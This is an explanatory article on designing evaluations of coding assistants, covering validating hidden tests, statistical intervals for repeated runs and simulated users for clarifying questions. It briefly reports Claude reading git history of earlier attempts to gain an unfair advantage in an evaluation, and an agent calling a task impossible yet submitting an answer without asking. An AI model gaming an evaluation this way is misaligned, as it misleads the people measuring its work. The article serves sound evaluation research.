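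Static analysis examines code without running it. It suits rules that are hard to check from the program's behavior, such as which libraries a project may use. For most other rules, it is a poor substitute for running the code. For example, a search for `md5` will flag harmless uses, such as checking whether a file has changed, and miss passwords stored insecurely with another fast hash.

A model judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria) should be the last resort, because its verdicts can vary and need checking. Anthropic recommends using fixed program checks where possible and closely comparing a model judge's verdicts with those of human experts. It also suggests judging each criterion separately and letting the model answer "Unknown".

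Lu and colleagues reduced the effect of stray verdicts by having their judge score each patch three times, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for clarity, design and fit with the repository. A patch passed if its median total was at least 3 out of 6 and no criterion got a zero more than once. They applied the same standard to the developers' own code and discarded 34 of 309 tasks as a result.

A carefully designed model judge can agree with people fairly well. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, two experts and a model judge each made 1,000 judgments, and Cohen's kappa was between 0.69 and 0.78 for every pair. Those tasks came from areas such as finance and human resources, so a team judging code should measure how well its judge agrees with people on its own rubric.

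### Checking the tests themselves

Before running the assistant, the team should try its tests on several versions of the project for which it already knows the right verdict:

| Version | Stated test | Hidden ownership test |
|---|---|---|
| Project without the new feature | Fails | Passes |
| Correct solution | Passes | Passes |
| Correct solution built differently | Passes | Passes |
| Solution without the ownership check | Passes | Fails |

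The first row shows why the team must not score the hidden test by itself. Before anyone has built the download page, nobody can get Ana's invoice, including Ben, so the hidden test passes. Yao and colleagues also run tests on the unchanged project, because a test that already passes there provides no evidence about the new code.

Running the tests on the correct solution shows that they can be passed, and repeating the run several times shows whether the results are stable. Lu and colleagues required three identical passes in fresh copies of the project. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark on writing tests, also runs the tests three times and removes any whose behaviour changes.

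Running the tests on a correct solution with a different design reveals any tests that accept only one design. Suppose the team's first version of the ownership test required error code 403, which means "forbidden". A good solution might return 404, "not found", so that Ben can't learn which invoice numbers exist. The test would reject this solution even though it protects the invoice at least as well.

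The second solution should differ from the first wherever the prompt leaves a choice. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a model-written checker that passed all of the model's own trials but then rejected four of nine valid cases. The checker wrongly required an optional value, and the trials missed this because every valid example in them stated that value explicitly.

This fault is common when people or models derive tests from a single reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS's developers, who built the system to strengthen benchmark tests, inspected 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the reference patch. Writing tests from the prompt, as Yao and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem. For an unstated requirement, the team can write the test from the sentence it deleted.

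If no second developer is available, a model can write the other solution from the complete prompt without seeing the first one. Lu and colleagues had a model attempt each task this way. When the test results disagreed with a separate review of the model's code, the model that had written the tests revised them. The researchers then compared the old and new tests for 30 tasks whose tests had been revised, using code written by two other models. GPT-6 Astra decided which code was correct.

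| Code written by | Tests | Correct code rejected | Incorrect code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Original | 68.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Revised | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 80.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Revised | 48.9% | 30.0% |

The original tests rejected most of the correct code. The tests for these 30 tasks were probably worse than average, because the researchers chose tasks whose tests had needed revision. The revised tests accepted more correct code, but also more incorrect code. A team that loosens a test therefore needs to check that the test still catches the fault.

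For that, the team takes the correct solution and breaks one requirement on purpose:

```python
invoice = Invoice.get(id=invoice_id, owner=user)   # correct
invoice = Invoice.get(id=invoice_id)               # broken on purpose
```

The broken version should still pass the stated test, or the hidden test adds nothing. The team needs at least one such version for each deleted requirement, and more if code could break the requirement in several ways. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large changes to existing software, similarly requires each broken solution to pass the existing tests that protect old behaviour. Each solution must also be labelled with the requirement it violates and come with a concrete situation in which it behaves differently from the reference. SWE-Clar also includes deliberately wrong solutions.

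The first tests that Lu and colleagues' system wrote missed 271 of 1,307 broken versions (20.7%). In one task, a server had a list of permitted visitors, which could contain single internet addresses and ranges of addresses. An empty list was supposed to admit everyone. The broken version also admitted everyone when the list contained only ranges, but the first tests used only lists with both kinds of entry. A new test used a list containing only one range and a visitor from outside that range.

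The model that wrote the tests never had access to the code of the broken versions. If its tests missed a broken version, the model was told only which requirement that version broke, in what situation, and what went wrong. This made it harder to write a test that detected one particular fault in the code instead of checking the requirement.

Tests can catch every broken version and still be incomplete. The tests in *TEA-Bench-BR* (2026), a benchmark on turning clinical rules into code, caught all 1,955 broken versions. The paper concludes only that the tests cover the types of error it had listed, because the errors and the tests were aimed at the same boundaries.

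Reading some of the assistant's code after the first runs is therefore worthwhile. Yao and colleagues compared cheaper methods with a full audit of every attempt on three benchmarks. Extra tests written before seeing any attempt found only 13.4% of the faulty attempts the full audit found. When the researchers also audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, they found 72.4%, at about 15% of the full audit's cost.

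The reused tests need checking too. Only about half of the attempts that this method rejected had also failed the full audit, mainly because some prompts were unclear. If the team adds a test after seeing the assistant's code, it should check that test on the known solutions as before, then rescore the runs of both prompts.

### Running both prompts

Suppose the shop's team runs each prompt 20 times. Every run should start with a new copy of the project and database, with nothing left over from earlier runs. In some of its evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history of previous attempts.

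The two prompts also need the same model, settings, time limit and computing resources. Anthropic found that changing only the computing resources changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points. Alternating between the prompts also helps, because any change in the model or the service then affects both. Microsoft (2026) warns that the names of users and folders can influence an agent, so the project shouldn't be in a folder called `ownership-test`.

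Repeated runs are necessary even if the team turns off the model's deliberate randomness by setting its temperature to zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unchanged agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied at temperature zero.

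The team should also decide in advance which failures to exclude. It can repeat a run if the testing service loses its connection, because that failure is unrelated to the assistant. If the assistant runs out of time, the run normally counts as a failure, since a user would have received no finished code.

### Separating omission from inability

Let s be the share of runs that meet a requirement with the shortened prompt, and c the share that meet it with the complete prompt. Then:

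loss due to omission = c − s

failure even when told = 1 − c

The two add up to 1 − s, the total failure rate with the shortened prompt. The comparison is most useful for runs that pass the stated test, because the team can learn little about ownership from code that can't produce an invoice. The team should also report how many runs fail the stated test with each prompt, in case the shortened prompt makes the whole feature harder to build.

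In the invented example, 19 of the 20 runs with the shortened prompt pass the stated test, and 7 of those 19 ignore ownership. All 20 runs with the complete prompt pass the stated test.

| Requirement | s | c | Loss due to omission | Failure even when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner can download the invoice | 12 of 19 (63%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 points | 5% |
| Names appear correctly in any alphabet | 9 of 19 (47%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 8 points | 45% |
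| A download changes no stored data | 19 of 19 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 points | 0% |

The failure rate for ownership is 37% with the shortened prompt and 5% when the prompt states the requirement, so the assistant can usually write the check but often doesn't infer that it should. The assistant gets the names wrong almost as often when the prompt mentions them as when it doesn't, so adding a sentence to the prompt will not help much. It may be picking a font that lacks the necessary characters.

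Scoring the requirements separately reveals this difference. A single figure like the Intent Violation Rate would not show which problem a clearer prompt could solve.

The loss can be negative, because a longer prompt sometimes makes a model perform worse, as Akli and colleagues found with contest problems. If c is close to zero, the team should first suspect a mistake in its own work. According to Anthropic, when a strong model fails every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task.

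The same calculation works for whole tasks. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna passed every acceptance test on 6% of tasks when it built the software from incomplete requests and could not ask questions. With the complete requirements, it passed every test on 75% of tasks. The missing information therefore accounts for the difference of 69 percentage points, and the model failed the other 25% of tasks even with the complete requirements. But much of the missing information was known only to the client, so the 69 points do not measure failures of inference.

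### What 20 runs can show

The 37% failure rate for ownership is only an estimate. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty. If p is the observed share and n the number of runs, its 95% limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 7 failures in 19 runs, the interval is about 19% to 59%. The assistant might ignore ownership in one run out of five or in more than half. Either rate would be unacceptable for private invoices, so the team can act without knowing the exact rate.

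The difference between the prompts is just as uncertain. Newcombe's standard method for combining the two Wilson intervals puts the loss from the omission between about 6 and 54 percentage points. The omission almost certainly does some harm, but 20 runs per prompt are too few to tell how much.

Small differences between assistants are even harder to establish. Suppose a second assistant ignores ownership in only 4 of 19 working runs (21%). By the same method, its true failure rate could be anywhere from 41 percentage points lower than the first assistant's to 13 points higher, so the team would have no good reason to switch.

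A perfect result also needs care. As with programs that all agree, n independent runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 149 | just under 2% |

The 20 clean runs for the stored data are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, or one download feature in seven. The team would need 59 clean runs to rule out a rate of 5% or more, and 149 to support the 98% standard that Yang and colleagues used for a successful guess.

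Microsoft recommends at least five runs per scenario to distinguish a real result from noise. Five runs can reveal a frequent failure, but they can't show that a requirement is safe to leave out. If a single failure would expose customers' data, stating the requirement takes much less work than running the 59 or more trials needed to justify leaving it out.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

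All of these intervals estimate only how often the assistant would ignore ownership if the team asked for the same invoice page again in the same project. More runs of the invoice task will hardly help the shop estimate how often the assistant ignores ownership in other features, such as changing a delivery address or cancelling an order.

If an assistant always checks ownership in half of the shop's features and never in the other half, its overall failure rate is 50%, but a thousand runs of one feature will show a rate of either 0% or 100%. Every run starts with the same prompt and files, so the same example or habit can lead the assistant to the same choice each time.

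DevIntent's all-or-nothing results came close to this extreme. Treating Claude Sonnet 4.6's 231 working solutions as independent would have given a 95% interval of about 48% to 61% for its violation rate. Haing and colleagues instead resampled whole problems, and their interval was about twice as wide. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, cites work by Miller in which proper standard errors were sometimes more than three times as large as the usual ones.

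Results on larger tasks vary more between runs, but they are still usually the same. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, an agent's three runs on a task all had the same result in 77% of cases.

A rough formula shows what this costs. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, define ρ as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to chance differences between runs. If a team runs each task m times, its results are worth about as much as this number of independent runs:

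(number of tasks × m) ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the team can do 200 runs. Running ten tasks 20 times each gives about as much information about the overall rate as 12 independent runs, while running 40 tasks five times each gives about as much as 48. Spreading the runs over more tasks makes the estimate of the overall rate much more precise, but makes the estimate for each task less precise.

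To calculate an overall result, the team should work out s and c for each task, average the differences, and base the interval on the number of tasks. For example, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compared two configurations of an agent on five tasks and ran each configuration three times. Averaging the repeats left five pairs of scores, and the difference between the configurations was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The interval includes zero, so the improvement might not be real.

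Even with many tasks, extra runs can help detect a small change. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36. But those runs would show only that the agent had improved on the benchmark's tasks. To get a result that applies to its own work, the shop's team should choose features at random from those it has recently built or plans to build. If it picks only features where it expects trouble, the average will overstate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use.

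## Testing whether the assistant asks instead of guessing

The poll team deliberately didn't say in its prompt whether people can download results while voting is still open. Only the team knows the answer, so the assistant should ask.

Testing the code can't show whether the assistant asked about a missing requirement or guessed it, because code based on a lucky guess can pass the same tests. The team needs a test that records the assistant's questions as well as the result.

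### How the test works

Someone has to answer the assistant's questions. Researchers usually give this job to a simulated user, a second model that holds the complete requirements and can answer questions in hundreds of runs. The test has five steps:

1. Write the complete requirements, then delete the decisions that only the requester can make.
2. Check that the assistant can't succeed without the deleted information and usually can with it.
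3. Give the assistant the shortened request, the project files and a way to ask questions.
4. Have the simulated user answer, and check that each reply covers only what the assistant asked.
5. Run hidden tests on the finished code, and compare the questions with the list of deleted decisions.

The second step keeps lucky guesses out of the results. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time, and at least one model passed it nearly 90% of the time when given all the answers. It also excluded values an experienced developer might guess, such as three retries after a failed connection.

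A yes-or-no decision like the poll team's can't meet the 5% standard, but the team can instead vary the answer between runs. The simulated user wants the results hidden until voting ends in half the runs and visible in the other half, and the hidden test changes to match. An assistant that always makes the same choice without asking will then fail half the runs, while one that asks can pass them all.

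The fourth step matters because a simulated user can easily reveal too much. If the assistant asks "Is there anything else I should know?", a model with the full list might recite it, and the assistant would learn requirements it had never thought about. The simplest protection is to write the answers in advance:

```python
ANSWERS = {
    "Can people see results before voting ends?":
        "No, hide them until the poll closes.",
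}

def simulated_user(question):
    topic = judge.match(question, list(ANSWERS))
    return ANSWERS.get(topic, "I don't have that information.")
```

Here `judge` is a model that decides which prepared question, if any, the assistant's question matches. HiL-Bench works similarly, giving at most one answer per question and none if the question is too broad. In ICAE-Bench, the benchmark of whole projects described earlier, Peng and colleagues allow up to three prepared answers per reply, and the simulated user never sees the original code or the hidden tests. But the judge can make mistakes. On a sample people had labelled, HiL-Bench's judge recognised 91% of the valid questions, so some good questions probably went unanswered.

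Replies that a model writes freely sound more natural but need more checking. In *SWE-Clar*, a supervisor model reads every reply before the coding agent sees it. The supervisor sends back replies that are wrong or incomplete, or that reveal unrelated requirements. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the simulated client has to ask which part the agent wants to discuss first. Of the replies to 4,418 questions, the supervisor sent back 561 at least once. Revision changed 46.0% of these from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. The corrected replies, about 6% of the total, would otherwise have misinformed the agent.

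### How much asking helps

SWE-Clar, published in October 2026, has 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra identified the important requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks.

The agent questions the simulated client until it decides it knows enough. The benchmark then copies everything the agent has learned into two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, and a judge gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The runs are separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would reveal that some do not.

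| Model | Tasks delivered | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

The order of the top two models is uncertain because the 95% intervals for their delivery scores overlap, at 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% to 72% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the acceptance tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage.

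To find out how much the questions helped, the researchers ran two of the models again, once with no way to ask and once with the complete requirements:

| Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 51.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 69 percentage points when information was missing. Asking questions recovered 43 of those points (62.3%), leaving a loss of 26.

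Part of the remaining loss occurred because the agents stopped asking too soon. Excluding unusually short and long conversations, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements by the end, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the others from the files. They also misunderstood some of what they heard, giving wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

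An agent can also understand a requirement and still write the wrong code. This happened with 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its code first converted the input to a list. In Python, `list({})` gives `[]`, so an invalid empty dictionary became a valid empty list and caused no error.

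The opposite happened in another task, where the same model's answer did not mention what the program should do when a search filter matches nothing, but its code handled the case correctly. Asking an assistant to summarise the requirements is therefore a useful check on its understanding, but it can't replace the hidden tests.

ICAE-Bench provides further evidence that an assistant may obtain an answer and still fail to use it well. Its requests come at three levels of detail. At the lowest level, which omits most details, GPT-5.5 obtained 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 obtained 69.6%, yet GPT-5.5 passed slightly fewer test cases. On the 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues also gave agents every available answer at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than with the complete requirements document. The answers were in fragments, which the agents had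 to organise and remember while they built the project.

### Asking before or during the work

Agents in SWE-Clar did much better when they finished asking questions before they started to code. When they could also ask while coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's delivery score fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Their understanding scores fell too. The researchers suggest that the agents may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, but did not test this explanation.

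Asking before looking at the project doesn't work well either. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61% of the missing points when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the text of the request. Many gaps become visible only when the agent explores. For example, it may find seven columns that could each be the "overall" rating. This is compatible with the SWE-Clar result, because agents there could read the files before and between their questions. For new software, the best order seems to be to explore, then ask, then write the code.

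### Whether agents ask without being told to

SWE-Clar's agents had instructions to ask about missing details, so the benchmark measures how well they ask but not whether they would ask unprompted. Results from methods such as ClarifyGPT and CONTRA have the same limitation because these methods build the questions into the procedure.

HiL-Bench comes closer to testing this. It has 150 tasks based on SWE-bench Pro and 150 in which the agent writes a database query. In each task, trained annotators created three to five gaps by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agent has to decide when to use a tool called `ask_human`. The paper does not include the agents' instructions, so it is unclear how strongly they encouraged the agents to ask questions.

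As in the test of CONTRA, recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, precision is the share of its questions that addressed a gap, and the F1 score combines the two. An agent that asks about everything gets a low F1 score. For example, if there are five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its F1 score is 14.5%.

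The table shows results on the coding tasks for six of the ten models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Solved | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 55% | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 35% | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
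| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 14% | 55% | 22% |

The four models that Trinh and colleagues tested this way solved 67% to 85% of the coding tasks when given complete information. Most of the difference is therefore due to the models not asking about gaps or not using the answers. The tasks had an average of 3.6 gaps, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.5 questions per task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, but only about a quarter of them addressed a gap. In some database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the task was impossible as described, but submitted an answer instead of asking a question.

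The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 29% of coding and database tasks combined. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) still put the limit at around 30%. Neither figure covers the GPT-6 generation, which may ask questions more readily.

How often an agent asks also depends heavily on its instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave agents either the original or the short version. When the prompt did not mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. The study then tried three levels of encouragement, from telling the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear to saying that asking was critical to success.

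In the table, "missed" is the share of short issues where the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of complete issues where it asked at least one.

| Model | Missed, weakest | Needless, weakest | Missed, strongest | Needless, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
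| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 tell the two kinds of issue apart. It made Llama ask about nearly everything, had the opposite effect on DeepSeek, and made no difference to Qwen. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that explored first and asked later counted as not asking. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the design is worth copying. If the team ran only the short version, Llama would look excellent under strong encouragement, because it missed just 6% of the issues that called for a question.

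Teams should test the assistant with the same instructions they use every day. If those instructions don't mention asking questions, a test that encourages questions will overestimate how often the assistant asks in practice.

### The cost of questions

Every question interrupts someone, and many questions bring in nothing new. Suppose that the assistant asks the poll team four questions about the CSV download:

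| Question | Is it worth asking? |
|---|---|
| Can people download results before voting ends? | Yes, only the requester knows |
| Should the file be in CSV format? | No, the request says so |
| Which web framework does the site use? | No, the project files show it |
| Which database index will the query use? | No, the requester probably can't say |

The assistant asked about the only missing decision, so recall is 100%. Precision is 25%, and the F1 score is 40%. If the team records the type of each needless question, it can see whether the assistant fails to read the request, fails to read the files, or misjudges what the requester knows.

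In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required agents to ask questions and examined what they asked. DeepSeek-V2 asked which files to change in 31% of issues and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 9%, although this information could be found in the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and obtained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4.

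Extra questions also bring diminishing returns. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had one model ask questions about a shortened issue and passed the answers to a separate coding agent. They counted a question as answerable if its answer was in the complete issue but not in the shortened one. As the number of questions grew, the share of answerable ones fell and the success rate levelled off.

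The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to avoid questions that were redundant, generic or unanswerable and to favour the kinds of information that seemed to help most. Error messages and other details of the failure came first. The table shows the results on 250 issues:

| Who asked | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
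| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, complete issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 | |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three issues, so their success rates are effectively equal, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. The low shares of answerable questions are partly due to how "answerable" was defined, because a real user may know things that the original issue does not mention.

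Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see or do, such as sharing an error message, giving a version number or running a short command, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings. For one issue in Matplotlib, a charting library, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano asked only redundant ones. CLARITI did better by asking none, since those questions would have wasted the user's time.

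The researchers also argue that unanswerable questions do harm, because a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions solved only 24.4% of the issues. This evidence is weak, since about 34% of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, which helped the agent solve 29.6%. Something other than answerability must explain at least part of the drop.

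Another way to measure the burden is to count conversation turns. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed or blurred information in 750 short programming problems and told eleven agents to ask about it. Because the agents were told to ask, the benchmark, like SWE-Clar, can't show whether they would ask unprompted. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details, on average by turn 1.5, often by putting several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, on average by turn 2.4, because it tended to ask one thing at a time.

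The average number of turns is misleading without recall, since it includes only the details that an agent recovered. The coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, needed fewer turns than Claude Opus 4.1 (1.6 against 1.9), but it recovered only 40% of the details, compared with 93%. Li and colleagues therefore also give each recovered detail a weight that depends on when the agent obtained it:

weight = 1 ÷ log₂(turn + 1)

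A detail the agent recovers in the first turn counts as 1, one in the second as 0.63, one in the third as 0.5, and one it never recovers as 0. The average over all details is about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.29 for Aider. The score doesn't account for how many questions each message contains, so a team should count those too.

### Users who give vague answers

Most simulated users are patient and precise, which makes asking look more productive than it may be with real people. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulated three kinds of user based on records of developers working with coding agents: one gives exact answers, one is vague, and one changes the requirements during the conversation. Six models questioned these users about 341 games, small apps and websites, then wrote a requirements document for each.

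On average, 45% of the models' questions clarified at least one requirement when the user was precise. The share fell to 18% with vague users and 21% with users who changed their minds. GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds with a precise user but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague one. It had the lowest share of useful questions of all six models, yet it wrote the most accurate documents.

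A team whose requests come from customers or managers should therefore include a simulated user who gives vague answers, using an instruction such as "answer in one short sentence and leave out details unless asked twice". The prepared answers still define the requirements, so the hidden tests can stay the same.

### When to state an assumption instead

The alternative to asking is to choose an answer and tell the requester. This is often better for small decisions. Let q be the cost of a question, p the chance that the assistant's choice is wrong, and r the extra cost of correcting it later. Asking is worthwhile if:

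q < p × r

Suppose the assistant has to choose the column headings in the CSV file. If there is a 30% chance that the team would want different ones, and changing them takes two minutes, guessing wastes an average of 0.6 minutes. Interrupting the team to ask would probably waste more time, so the assistant should pick sensible headings and mention them.

The assistant should, however, ask whether to show early results. The developers in the team's survey were split, so either choice has a good chance of being wrong, and nobody can undo the influence of early results on later voters. If nobody is available to answer, the assistant should hide the results, because that choice is easier to reverse, and say that it did so at the start of its final message.

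Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that writing assumptions down is useful. They had GPT-5.6 Sol build software from a one-line request, from a requirements document that it had written without asking anyone, and from a document that it had written after asking questions. Each figure is a score out of 1:

| Type of software | Request only | Document without questions | Document after questions |
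|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The document helped even though nobody read or corrected it, perhaps because the model had to plan before it wrote code. Asking helped further in all three cases. No user corrected the model's written assumptions in the experiment, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap such corrections would close.

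A stated assumption helps the requester only if they notice it and can see the alternative. "People can download results while voting is open; tell me if you would rather hide them" gives both the assumption and the alternative, while "I implemented the download as requested" gives neither. The team can have a model judge read each final message and sort the runs by whether the assistant asked, stated its assumption, or did neither. Asking and stating the assumption can both count as a pass for minor decisions, but only asking should count for decisions like whether to show results before voting closes, when the simulated user is available.

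The team should also count the assumptions in each message, because an assistant could pass this test by listing every choice it made. A requester who reads thirty assumptions about headings and file names may overlook the one about when results become public.

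## What to do when an inference fails the test

When a coding assistant often misses a requirement, the team can state the requirement, check for it automatically, have the assistant ask about it, or accept the risk. The best choice depends partly on whether stating the requirement helps. On the shop's invoice page, stating it helped with ownership but hardly at all with names in different alphabets.

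A requirement that concerns one feature belongs in the request. If it applies to many features, the team can put it in a standing instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, which many coding agents read at the start of every session:

```markdown
- Customers may open only their own invoices, orders and addresses.
- Parts of a split payment must add up to the exact total.
```

Developers then don't have to remember the rule each time, but the agent also has to read it during unrelated tasks.

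An automatic check is a test or other program that examines every change and blocks any that break the rule. It works regardless of who wrote the code or what caused the mistake. But someone has to write and maintain it, and a program can't detect every kind of mistake.

Asking the requester is appropriate for decisions only they can make, but each question takes up their time. Accepting the risk makes sense when mistakes are rare or quick to fix.

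### How much a fuller specification helps

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) measured the effect of writing down requirements before prompting a model. Their 72 participants had all taken a course in requirements engineering. Each used the free version of ChatGPT-4o to write one of two Python functions. One function suggests meeting times, and the other decides whether the available resources can satisfy a list of requests. The task descriptions left a lot unspecified. For example, meetings had to fall within "typical working hours", which the description did not define.

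The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 24. The first group could prompt the model however they liked. The second group started by filling in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group filled in a longer template that added invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

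| | No template | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tests failed | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Invariant tests failed | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Constraint tests failed | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Tests failed through unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge-case tests failed | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Tie-breaking tests failed | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Participants' overestimate of their pass rate (points) | 22.8 | 5.7 | −22.2 |

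The full template cut failures by 47.2%, and the short one by only 8.7%. The full template also changed how much people trusted their code. Participants without a template expected to pass about 58% of the tests and passed 35%. Those with the full template expected to pass about 43% and passed 66%. Writing out the edge cases may have made them more aware of what could go wrong. Underconfident people may spend time rechecking good code, but that is safer than releasing bad code.

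Even with the full template, a third of the tests failed, and only one of the 72 programs passed them all. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The three groups differed clearly in a direct comparison (p < 0.001). In a model that adjusted for the task, the full template roughly halved failures (95% confidence interval 7% to 76% reduction), but this adjusted effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205).

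The hidden tests probably favoured the full template as well. Onagh and Nayebi sorted them into classes, such as invariants, edge cases and ties, that nearly match the template's fields, so participants who filled in those fields were thinking about what the tests would check. The tests did not cover security or speed, which the template doesn't mention, so the experiment can't show whether the template would help with either.

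Onagh and Nayebi's study also doesn't show which fields matter most. They report that the odds of passing a test were 2.80 times as high when a specification included functional requirements (what the software should do), and 2.62 times as high when it included invariants or forbidden behaviour. But the short template had no fields for these, and the odds of passing, calculated from the average scores, were also 2.80 times as high with the full template as with the short one. The figure for functional requirements may therefore reflect only the difference between the two template groups.

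Finally, the participants used ChatGPT-4o, an old model, in a chat window. A current agent would probably infer more requirements on its own, leaving less for a template to add.

The researchers also gave everyone a new requirement after the first version, such as that no meeting may start after 15:00 on a Friday. The revision broke previously passing tests in eight programs. Four came from the full-template group, two from the short-template group and two from the group without a template. Eight cases are too few to show whether the full template reduced the number of tests broken per program. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that it did, because the four full-template programs lost one test each, while the two short-template programs lost 4.5 on average. But the two programs written without a template also lost only one test each.

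### The limits of stating everything

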